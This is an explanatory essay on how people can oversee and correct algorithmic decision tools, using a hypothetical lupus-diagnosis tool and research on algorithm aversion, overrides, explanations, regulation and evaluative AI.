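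People can control a decision tool by setting its aims and limits, which shape many cases at once. A driver can tell a navigation app to avoid certain roads, and a hospital can cap the total painkiller a patient receives over several hours. In a tool that helps doctors diagnose lupus, the most important setting might be the probability at which it raises the diagnosis. If a clinic lowers that threshold from 60% to 20%, the software will miss fewer patients with lupus but send more people without it for tests. The choice of threshold can't be settled on technical grounds alone, because it depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless test.

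Control over aims is powerful and easy to misuse because one setting affects every patient, and the effects of a bad setting may take months to show. Clinicians may not have this control if the vendor chose the threshold, or if managers chose it with the cost of referrals in mind. They can then freely accept or reject each suggestion, but someone else determines which suggestions appear.

### Editing the output

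People often stop using an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even when their own mistakes are bigger. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its output. In their first study, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 American high school students to predict how the student ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could instead rely on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

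When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. The figure rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

A second study, with 816 people online, tested tighter limits on changing the model's forecasts. When people couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. A change of 2 percentiles can remove at most 2 points from an average error of 17.5, so people in the last group had almost no control over the result, but they were still far more willing to use the model than people who couldn't change it at all.

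Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control and weren't very sensitive to how much. As they note, this is good news for managers who want staff to use accurate algorithms, but it's less reassuring as evidence about empowerment. A vendor could add a slider that moves the probability of lupus by two points, and clinicians might accept the software more readily without becoming any better able to correct it.

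The gains in accuracy also came from relying on the model, not from improving it. In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned at random, then chose a method for ten more. The second round had these average errors:

| Method people chose | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model alone | 18.2 |
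| The model, with any changes | 20.3 |
| Their own forecasts | 24.5 |

The people who chose each method may have differed in other ways. But in the first round, when methods were assigned at random, those who had to use the model unchanged also did significantly better than those who could change it freely. Dietvorst and colleagues admit that participants often made the forecasts worse, but argue that this is acceptable if people would otherwise ignore the model. They also note that larger changes may help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. A clinician who has examined the patient may well have such information, whereas these participants saw only the variables the model had already used.

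A more recent test gives similar results. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals. When participants couldn't alter the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes. About half the participants also saw charts of how the model used factors such as temperature and time of day. The charts made little difference to whether participants chose the model (63.9% against 60.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance).

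People who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bikes on average, compared with about 80 for the model. Even so, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this to suggest that people can identify and correct a model's shortcomings. Some may have, but luck could explain part of the result, because anyone who slightly changes the model's predictions will sometimes do a little better than the model.

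Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the earlier findings on editing and reported problems reproducing them. They also tested giving people control earlier, by letting them choose which factors and which type of algorithm went into the model.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) casts doubt on relying on people to catch a machine's worst errors. In the experiment, 292 people made forecasts about students, with a recommendation from either a model or another person. Participants knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change the recommendation, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But they were less likely to change a recommendation when it was badly wrong than when it was slightly wrong, and their changes to the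 badly wrong ones tended to be smaller. People can correct errors only if they can tell where the errors are, and letting them edit a recommendation doesn't help them find its errors.

### Overriding the system

An override sets the system's answer aside completely, as when firefighters take over a lift. How useful it is depends on what the person knows that the system doesn't. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the decisions came from one US city and the data began in October 2016.

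Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. There was suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. A court could prevent the other judges' mistakes by removing the override for everyone, but it would then lose what its best judges know.

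Those mistakes harm defendants, and may harm some more than others, so giving judges more control can make sentencing less fair. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a sentencing study in which race was among the factors that predicted when judges departed from algorithmic advice, with longer sentences for Black people.

An override can also fail because people are afraid to use it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that, besides informing people, a recommendation can become a default that is risky to depart from. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence for this in a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. These results are consistent with the recommendation making leniency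 less risky for the judge, presumably because a judge who followed it can point to it if the defendant reoffends.

Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk losing their licence or being prosecuted. Buijsman and colleagues, drawing on work by Pozzi, add that its prediction of addiction uses the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A patient in severe pain might therefore be flagged because of drugs bought for a dog after surgery. The doctor can ask about the purchases and find out that the warning is mistaken. That knowledge makes the doctor's ability to override the system valuable, but the doctor still has a strong personal reason not to use it.

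Doctors also risk NarxCare's label only for prescribing too much. A doctor who wrongly refuses the patient with the dog does not get the label, but the refusal harms the patient.

Authorities have a legitimate reason to watch opioid prescribing, since careless doctors can do great harm, and an override that nobody reviews would protect those doctors too. The problem is treating disagreement with the software as evidence of bad prescribing. A fairer review would sample both cases where the doctor followed the system and cases where they didn't, and judge them all on the patient's circumstances. Buijsman and colleagues suggest a simpler fix for the pet problem, which is to have a supporting system highlight prescriptions from vets.

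### Contesting a decision later

Some errors are discovered only after the decision. The clinician may learn from a specialist that the patient never had lupus, or a doctor may want to dispute the "overprescriber" label. Contesting a decision is a form of control on Shneiderman's longer time frames. It usually can't undo the first decision, but it can correct a record, reverse a penalty or get the software changed. It requires a log of what the system showed and what the person did, which is why Shneiderman wants audit trails like aircraft flight recorders.

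The people a decision affects often need to contest it more than the decision-maker does. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives them the right to obtain human intervention in certain fully automated decisions and to challenge them. Such rights are hard to use when people don't know that an algorithm was involved. Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people subject to automated decisions often receive no notice and have no meaningful way to inspect those decisions.

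A person can also feel heard when their complaint changes nothing. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports three experiments in which people gave feedback to a system over several rounds and rated its accuracy after each one. The system's real accuracy stayed constant, but giving feedback affected how accurate people thought it was and how much they trusted it, depending on how subjective the task was. A "report an error" button on the lupus software could likewise change the clinician's opinion of the software even if the software stayed the same. To find out whether the button gives anyone control, a hospital would have to count how many reports led to a correction.

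### Oversight on paper

Many governments now rely on a human overseer to make algorithms safe. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for one. The GDPR restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions, but only with "meaningful human review".

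Green argues that the great majority of research finds people unable to supervise algorithms reliably. Policies that require this supervision can then do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and defend it by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

Green's remedy is to require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Adding a human overseer wouldn't make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights.

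The evidence doesn't rule out effective oversight, since a tenth of the judges in the bail study improved on the algorithm. Green's proposal allows for this by requiring proof that oversight works in each setting. Officials who use the system would gain no new power over it, but the public would have a say in whether to adopt it. Someone applying for welfare may well value that more than the caseworker's freedom to reject the system's recommendations.

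Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

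Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had built a control room that misled the operators, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators overrode the automatic safety system without the information they needed to do it well. The 737 MAX pilots had nearly the opposite problem, since they needed an override and hadn't learned how to use one.

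### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further than a rule that some human must be present. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, and the lupus software would probably be one in Europe, because diagnostic software usually needs an outside body's approval as a medical device. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risks, the overseers must be able to:

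- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A separate article obliges organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This answers part of Green's criticism, since a bare right to refuse would not meet that requirement. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A hospital could train its clinicians, warn them about automation bias and install a stop button, and the clinicians might still change the worst recommendations least, as Sele and Chugunova's participants did. The authority requirement could matter more in a case like NarxCare, because a doctor who risks prosecution for overriding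 a system has only nominal authority over it.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The dates in force for Article 14 are in the amended text.

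### Tools and teammates

Shneiderman thinks it is a mistake for designers to picture the computer as a colleague. "Computers are not teammates", he writes, rejecting the idea of "co-active partners" that he attributes to Johnson and colleagues (2014). He wants designers to use the strengths that computers have and people lack, such as advanced sensors and powerful algorithms, instead of imitating a human partner. He also questions IBM's advice that an AI system should "endear itself to the user".

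The two camps are closer in practice than they sound. Johnson and colleagues design for interdependence, in which people and machines rely on each other during a task, so they want people to be able to observe, predict and direct what the machine does. Shneiderman asks for systems that are comprehensible, predictable and controllable. A designer who followed either list would have told the 737 MAX pilots about MCAS.

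The teammate and tool views differ more over initiative. A good colleague speaks up without being asked, and sometimes objects. If the clinician is about to send a patient home, a system built as a teammate might interrupt to point out that the rash and the joint pain together suggest lupus. A strict tool would wait for a request, so it wouldn't help a clinician who didn't think to ask. But Shneiderman's own examples include cars that brake to avoid a collision, so he can't object to every machine that acts without being asked. His position is more plausible if it means that the clinician, or the clinic on the clinician's behalf, should decide when the software may interrupt and be able to change that later.

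The strongest reason to call diagnostic software a "tool" rather than a "teammate" is responsibility. When a human team fails, its members share the blame, and a medical board can question each of them, but it can't discipline software. If a hospital counts its lupus software as a team member and the team misses a diagnosis, the clinician is the only member who can answer for it. The vendor and the managers who chose the settings are overlooked because they were never counted as part of the team.

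## Explaining a recommendation: what it gives the decision-maker and where it fails

Clinicians who can override the lupus software still have to work out when to do so. Many designers try to help by adding an explanation, which is information about why the software produced its output or what evidence is relevant to the decision.

Suppose the software suggests lupus and lists a positive antibody test among its reasons. The clinician can check this in the lab report and may find that the result was only weakly positive. But if the software does badly with teenagers, the list won't show it, and the clinician would need to see the software's results across many patients. A clinician who reads such lists for a year might also learn which findings matter and come to need the software less. If the patient later disputes the diagnosis, a saved copy of the list could help show what went wrong, such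 as an antibody result that belonged to someone else.

An explanation can help a person check one output, see when the system fails, learn something lasting or challenge a decision. It can easily do one of these and fail at the rest. For example, a complete log of the software's inputs might settle a complaint months later but take far too long to read during an appointment.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, points out that people who use a decision tool make two judgements at once. A clinician, for example, has to judge what is wrong with the patient and whether the software's reasoning is sound. Conventional explanations mostly help with the second judgement. But understanding the software may not be enough to tell whether its answer is right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, give the extreme case of an algorithm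 that flips a coin. Its user can understand it perfectly and still need outside information to check an answer.

### Kinds of explanation

The main kinds would look quite different on the clinician's screen.

| Kind | What it shows | In the lupus case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How strongly each input pushed the output | The rash and the antibody result, highlighted in the record |
| Examples | Past cases that resemble this one | Three earlier patients with similar findings, two of whom had lupus |
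| Contrastive explanation | Why this answer and not another | "Lupus rather than rheumatoid arthritis, because of the rash" |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which change to the inputs would have changed the output | "With a negative antibody test, the suggestion would be a viral infection" |
| Stated confidence | The estimated chance that the output is correct | "Lupus: 72%" |
| A language model's written reasons | An argument in ordinary prose | A paragraph on why weeks of tiredness, sore joints and this rash suggest lupus |

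Feature importance works best when the user can see at once that something is wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine a program that labels a video "cat" and a map showing that it relied mostly on the grass, which would make anyone doubt the label. A clinician may find it much harder to judge whether an unusual blood marker deserves the weight the software gave it.

Miller objects that contrastive explanations give reasons for the recommendation and against everything else. A clinician who suspects a viral infection can learn why the software ranked it below lupus, but won't see the evidence for a viral infection. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option. Counterfactual explanations also leave out the evidence for the other options, although they can expose bias, for instance by showing that a job applicant would have passed if their gender alone were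 different.

A stated confidence of 72% is useful only if about 72 in 100 suggestions given that rating are correct, and many AI systems don't meet that standard without adjustment. Buijsman and colleagues note that tiny changes to an input can make a system produce a wildly wrong answer with high confidence. Written reasons are just more output from a language model, so they can be fluent and medically sensible without describing how the software reached its answer.

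### Whether explanations improve decisions

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. But the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Participants would have done better by always agreeing with it, so anything that made them agree more often would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them think.

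Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern across earlier studies and designed an experiment to avoid it. They recruited 1,626 people online for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which consisted of highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the law questions.

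On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights also explained the answer. Adding explanations made no significant difference on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explanations helped people reject the AI's mistakes, possibly because most of those mistakes were easy to spot.

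Poor machine-written explanations can't account for all of this. A researcher chose the highlights for some of the reviews and prepared all the arguments for the law questions, and the results were no better. Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer without its confidence score, so their experiment shows that explanations added little to the score, but not how much the score itself helped.

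In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a more thorough kind of openness: showing people the whole model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each flat, but the researchers made the predictions of both versions practically the same.

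In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. They didn't follow it any more closely than people who saw only predictions from the eight-fact version, though following it would have made them more accurate on ordinary flats. Participants also priced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the cause was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had similar results.

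Buijsman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that explanations don't help people anticipate what a system will do. That fits the results for the eight-fact formula, which people found hardest to predict. But the two-fact formula clearly did help people anticipate the system, though it didn't lead to better decisions.

More recent experiments have also found it hard to improve people's ability to spot errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that combined several types of data. Participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw only the overall advice. The figure was 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% with explanations plus separate advice based on each type of data.

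Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The fuller displays reduced under-reliance by making people follow the AI more often, but they did not help people tell good advice from bad. With a less accurate AI, the same shift could have made decisions worse.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, detailed reasoning didn't immediately change how people relied on the AI. They relied on it more selectively when it showed its confidence or asked them questions, although they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether debugging the AI themselves would make people more critical. It found no improvement in their estimates of the AI's performance or in how appropriately they relied on it.

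There is less evidence about the reasons language models write for their recommendations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research on generative AI in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Clickable sources helped people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. This may be because a source gives the reader something outside the model to check, but language models sometimes invent sources, so a link is of little use until someone opens it. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. Most of this research used multiple-choice questions with one right answer, which are much simpler than a patient's history.

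Buijsman and colleagues conclude that current explanations do little to improve decisions. Miller concludes the same but lists some exceptions, including a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues that Buijsman and colleagues cite as evidence of little or no benefit. So the reviewers don't entirely agree on what the experiments found. It's also unclear whether explanations teach people anything lasting, since the studies by Bansal and colleagues and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured decisions only while people had the AI's help.

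### The cost of checking

Explanations don't help people who ignore them. Miller describes expert board-game players with an AI assistant, many of whom didn't really engage with its recommendations or the reasons for them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that this may be a sensible choice, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they could lose from a mistake, and many explanations take about as much effort to check as doing the task from scratch.

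For example, suppose diagnostic software is wrong in one case in ten, and the clinician using it would give up 60 minutes to avoid a wrong diagnosis. Assume for now that checking the software's answer or working without it always leads to the right diagnosis, and that correcting an error takes no extra time.

| What the clinician does | Minutes spent | Expected loss from errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
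| Accepts the suggestion unchecked | 0 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 6 |
| Diagnoses the patient alone | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Checks a page of written reasons against the record | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks two linked test results | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the software offers only the page of reasons, the clinician loses least on average by accepting the suggestion unchecked, just as with no explanation. The two linked results make checking worthwhile. Higher stakes can too. If the clinician would give up 150 minutes to avoid a wrong diagnosis, accepting the suggestion unchecked means an expected loss of 15 minutes, and even the page of reasons is worth reading.

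Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick the real exit of a maze from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), where finding the way alone took a lot of effort. It made no clear difference in 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes.

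The format of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" reduced over-reliance no more than giving no explanation, even in the large mazes, presumably because people had to trace each step themselves. When the highlighted route turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

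These results may explain why the highlighted reviews helped so little. Participants in that experiment took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so a highlight could save them little effort. For the lupus software, the maze results are a reason to show the antibody result with its date and normal range rather than add another paragraph of reasons.

Explanations are unusually helpful in mazes, though. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully would find the mistake. But a wrong diagnosis can come with reasons that are all true. The patient may have the rash, the sore joints and the positive test, and still not have lupus. If checking the two linked results caught only one error in five, the total in the example would rise from 2 minutes to 6.8, and accepting the suggestion unchecked would again have the lower total.

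### Warning of likely failure

Another approach is to warn the clinician when the software is likely to be wrong, without explaining how it works. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call such warnings defeaters, a term from philosophy for information that weakens the case for believing something. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the software is unreliable in this case, while a rebutting defeater is independent evidence that its answer is wrong.

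Suppose the screen shows an alert that the patient is unlike anyone in the software's training data. This is an undercutting defeater, because it doesn't make lupus any less likely in itself but makes the software's suggestion weaker evidence for lupus. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow a measure of that strength from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen:

strength of evidence = log [ P(suggestion, if the patient has lupus) / P(suggestion, if not) ]

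Suppose 20 in 100 patients with these symptoms have lupus. For ordinary patients, the software suggests lupus in 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Per 100 patients, it suggests lupus 26 times and is correct in 18 of them, or 69%. For unusual patients, suppose the rates are 60% and 40%. The software then suggests lupus 44 times and is correct in only 12, or 27%, barely above the 20% the clinician would have assumed without it. The strength of the evidence falls from log 9 to log 1.5, or from about 2.2 to 0.4 in natural logarithms. A test showing a recent viral infection that causes similar symptoms would be a rebutting defeater, because it makes lupus less likely whatever the software suggests.

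Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend that designers list the ways a system can go wrong and plan a warning for each, as engineers already do for mechanical failures. They describe five causes of wrong output, and the table applies each one to lupus.

| Why the output is wrong | A possible warning |
|---|---|
| The software makes some errors even on ordinary patients | Its confidence is low, or a separate test points to another disease |
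| The patient is unlike the training data, or circumstances have changed since | An alert that the training data included few patients under 16 |
| The software lacks a relevant fact | The patient mentions a new medicine that can cause similar symptoms |
| Its output reflects a social bias | The suggestion changes when only the patient's sex changes |
| It relies on a coincidence in the data | Research finds no real link between the disease and a pattern the software uses |

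The warning about bias should be treated carefully in medicine, because a suggestion that depends on the patient's sex may be sound. Lupus, for example, is much more common in women. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's argument that such traits are often irrelevant to the right answer fits hiring better. The warning about a missing fact comes from the patient. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that people affected by a decision should have a way to supply such information, which would also help them contest the decision.

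A warning is useful only if it reaches people in time. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. The crew had a schedule of commercial flights, and their instruments showed that the plane was climbing, whereas an attacking plane would have been descending. But the room was dark, the schedule was confusing, and the altitude data appeared on screens far from the one that tracked the plane's path.

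There is little direct evidence that defeaters improve decisions, and Buijsman and colleagues, who recommend them, write that empirical evidence is "still wanting". The most relevant test is the last of the experiments on New York flats, which added a message pointing out flats with unusual layouts. Without the message, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting its large mistakes, but the message essentially removed this disadvantage. This suggests that these people had been too busy reading the formula to notice the odd number of bathrooms. However, the researchers already knew which flats were unusual, whereas a hospital would need software to find its unusual patients, and that software would also make mistakes.

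The review experiment gives some idea of how many false alarms to expect. Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence. Seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the less confident half, so a warning on every review in that half would have caught those seven, but the other 18 warnings would have been false alarms. For those 25 reviews, they showed some participants the case for both answers. This made participants less inclined to agree with the AI, but no more accurate overall. Someone who correctly doubts the software still has to find the right answer, so a clinician who sees an alert about an unusual patient may need a specialist more than another message from the software.

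### The independent-review test in US law

The American exemption from medical device regulation depends partly on explanation, since one criterion is that professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA guidance of 29 January 2026 recommends that developers meet this criterion by disclosing:

- what the software is for, and which professionals and patients it is meant for
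- what information it uses and how good that information needs to be
- how the developers built and tested it, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies
- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including missing or unexpected data

The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways. The FDA gives examples of software that would fail only this criterion. One program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The screen doesn't make clear which parts of the patient's record the software used or which factors most influenced its suggestions, and the developers haven't disclosed enough about the training data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to their patients. The software is therefore a device, regardless of its accuracy.

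The lupus software could qualify for the exemption if it disclosed enough. The FDA's examples include software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and lab results. This software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A tool that showed only "lupus" when a viral infection was also plausible would not fit that example.

The FDA's list is better than asking only for reasons. Information about the training data could help a clinician see that a patient is unusual, and a note that a test result is missing is a simple defeater. The guidance also tells developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first, which is consistent with the results of the New York flats study.

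The FDA also considers how long checking takes, at least in urgent cases. Software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails the independent-review criterion because the professional probably won't have time for a review. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still hasn't made clear when a decision counts as time-critical. Ordinary appointments can also be too short. If reviewing suggestions takes five minutes per patient, a clinician who sees 30 patients a day would spend two and a half hours on it.

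The exemption in effect replaces some of the regulator's scrutiny with the clinician's. This leaves patients less protected if clinicians can see the basis of a recommendation but still miss its errors, as people often did in the experiments. Those experiments mostly tested highlights, formulas and short arguments, so they don't show how well the FDA's fuller disclosures would work. Under the guidance, developers may need to run usability tests to show that they meet the criterion. These tests would be more informative if developers included some wrong recommendations and reported how many the clinicians caught.

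## Evidence without a recommendation: evaluative AI

Highlights, written reasons and warnings all help the clinician decide whether to accept the software's suggestion of lupus. Miller would prefer that the software not start with a suggestion. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the clinician proposes a diagnosis and the software provides the evidence for and against it.

He explains the idea with two imaginary friends, both with an excellent record of judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what the person has in mind, gives the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative, but never gives an answer. An audience of more than 100 people at a talk chose between the two, and only three preferred Bluster. (The names may have helped.)

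### Why a recommendation might get in the way

Miller's argument is partly about control, since a clinician who rejects an AI's recommended diagnosis of lupus gets no help testing their own.

The rest of the argument is about how people think. When something puzzles people, they form hypotheses that would explain it and then judge how likely each one is. The philosopher Charles Peirce called this abductive reasoning. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found a similar pattern in expert decision-makers, who use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then consider them one by one. Good experts look for evidence against each possibility as well as for it. A recommendation disrupts this process by supplying a conclusion before the person has formed any hypotheses, and Miller thinks people then fixate on that conclusion.

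He cites a 2003 study by Jenny Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then tested it by looking for evidence against it.

That result supports only half of Miller's proposal. It is a good reason to show people the evidence against an idea, but it doesn't establish that the idea has to be their own. A tool could recommend lupus and list the findings that don't fit lupus underneath. Miller is right that tools that make recommendations typically leave out such evidence, but designers could add it without withholding the recommendation.

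### How it works

For the patient with the rash, a consultation might go like this:

1. The clinician notes the tiredness, sore joints and rash, and thinks of lupus and a viral infection.
2. The software filters out very unlikely diseases, and may add a likely one that the clinician hasn't considered.
3. The clinician selects lupus, and the software lists the findings for and against it.
4. The clinician does the same for the other diseases, drops some, and perhaps orders another test.
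5. The clinician decides, and records the diagnosis, the evidence and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

Miller's own example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible conditions. If the user selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back as evidence for it. The asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. Other researchers have since built working versions. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) includes a web application that shows positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. The prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) also lets users correct the evidence, and shows evidence they have confirmed in a different colour from evidence that only the AI has reported.

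The filtering in step 2 is hard because it has to show lupus to a clinician who wouldn't think to ask about it. Miller suggests highlighting every option whose probability is close to that of the most likely one. But if lupus is much more probable than every other disease, the list will contain only lupus, which is effectively a recommendation.

Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. For low-stakes decisions, or decisions at scale, a system that recommends an option may be better. He also concedes that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out how much each outcome matters to those affected. For example, if the treatment for lupus has unpleasant side effects, evidence about the disease doesn't help determine whether this patient would accept them.

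### Weight of evidence

To build such a tool, a designer needs to calculate how strongly each finding counts for or against each disease. One method is weight of evidence. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) defines it by the same ratio that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp used for a software suggestion, applied here to a single finding:

weight of evidence = log [ P(finding, if the patient has the disease) / P(finding, if not) ]

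A finding with a positive weight makes the disease more likely, one with a negative weight makes it less likely, and one with zero weight makes no difference. Adding the weights to the log odds of the disease before the findings gives the log odds after them.

Suppose the patient has either lupus or a viral infection, and 20 in 100 patients with these symptoms have lupus. This patient has a rash across the cheeks, and the illness began suddenly. The percentages below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

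| Finding | Among lupus patients | Among patients with a viral infection | Weight for lupus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash across the cheeks | 50% | 5% | log 10 = +2.3 |
| Sudden start | 10% | 50% | log 0.2 = −1.6 |
| Total | | | +0.7 |

The odds of lupus were 20 to 80 beforehand, and their logarithm is −1.4. Adding 0.7 gives −0.7, or odds of 1 to 2, so the patient has a one in three chance of lupus.

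The evidence on the screen can favour lupus even when the patient probably has a viral infection, because the weights leave out how common each disease was to begin with. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, point out that picking the option with the largest total works only when all the options started out equally likely. Diseases are rarely equally likely, so a clinician who reads the weights as a verdict will diagnose too many rare ones. The screen also needs to show how likely each disease was before the evidence was considered.

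Adding up the weights also assumes that the findings are independent of each other among patients with the same disease. If the software listed "rash across the cheeks" and "redness on the face" separately, it would count one rash twice, and its estimate of the chance of lupus would rise from 33% to 83%.

When there are only two possible diagnoses, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so examining both adds little. With three or more, a finding such as joint pain can support two of them at once, so comparing them is more informative.

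Le and colleagues also suggest multiplying each weight by a number for how important the user thinks the finding is. In a skin image, dense hair might get a high weight even though it's irrelevant, and a dermatologist could reduce that weight to zero. This control is more useful than a slider on the final probability because it draws on what the user knows.

Weights of evidence link each finding directly to a disease, which leaves no natural place for doubt about the finding itself. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a network of arguments that could include such doubts. Every piece of evidence and every hypothesis starts with a weight from 0 to 1. Weighted links between them represent support or attack, and a calculation over the whole network gives each hypothesis a final strength. A note that the antibody sample may have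 come from another patient would attack the test result, which would then lend less support to lupus. A clinician who disagreed with any weight could change it and see how the ranking of diseases changed.

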